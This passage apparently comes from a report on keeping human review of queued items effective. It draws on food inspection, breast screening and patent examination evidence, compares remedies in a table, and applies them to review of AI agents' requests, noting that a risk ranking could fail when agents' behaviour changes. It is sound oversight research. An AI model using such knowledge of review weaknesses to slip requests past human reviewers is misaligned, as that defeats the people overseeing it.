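Unpleasant consequences can discourage reviewers from rejecting items as much as paperwork can. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that inspectors cited fewer critical violations after the county around Seattle began to display food safety ratings at restaurants. Independent observers found no appreciable change in how safely restaurants handled food. The inspectors probably became more reluctant to cite problems once a citation could damage a restaurant's public rating.

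### Cost and evidence

The remedies differ in whether they save or use reviewers' time, and in how closely the tests resemble an overloaded queue.

| Remedy | Effect on reviewers' time | Main cost or risk | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by risk | can save time | faults in items ranked as safe | randomised trial in routine breast screening |
| Letting software clear items | saves the most | faults that no person sees | trial of two methods on the same scans |
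| More time or staff | adds hours | salaries | patent records before and after promotions |
| Breaks and volume limits | use time | unread items | airport and hospital records |
| Second readers | up to double the time per item | shared blind spots, more false rejections | routine use in breast screening |
| Peer review | uses about 2% | possible rise in false rejections | randomised trial with food inspectors |
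| Seeded items with feedback | use about 3% | unrealistic tests | airport records and covert tests |
| Easier justified rejections | can save time | careless rejections | patent experiment with expert comments |

Breast screening is a real review queue, so MASAI is more relevant than a laboratory study. But its radiologists had no imposed time limit, and a scan does not change to evade the software. A ranking of AI agents' requests could fail sooner, for example after an update changes how the agents behave.

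When a reviewer has far too little time, giving up a little more of it matters less than it may seem to. In the example of 500 items, giving up 2% of the day to peer review would lower the share of faults caught from 25.0% to 24.6%. If peer review raised the number of faults found by 17%, as it raised citations in Seattle, the share would reach about 29%. A good risk ranking would raise the share to 68%, so it is worth spending more than a third of the reviewer's day checking that the ranking still works.
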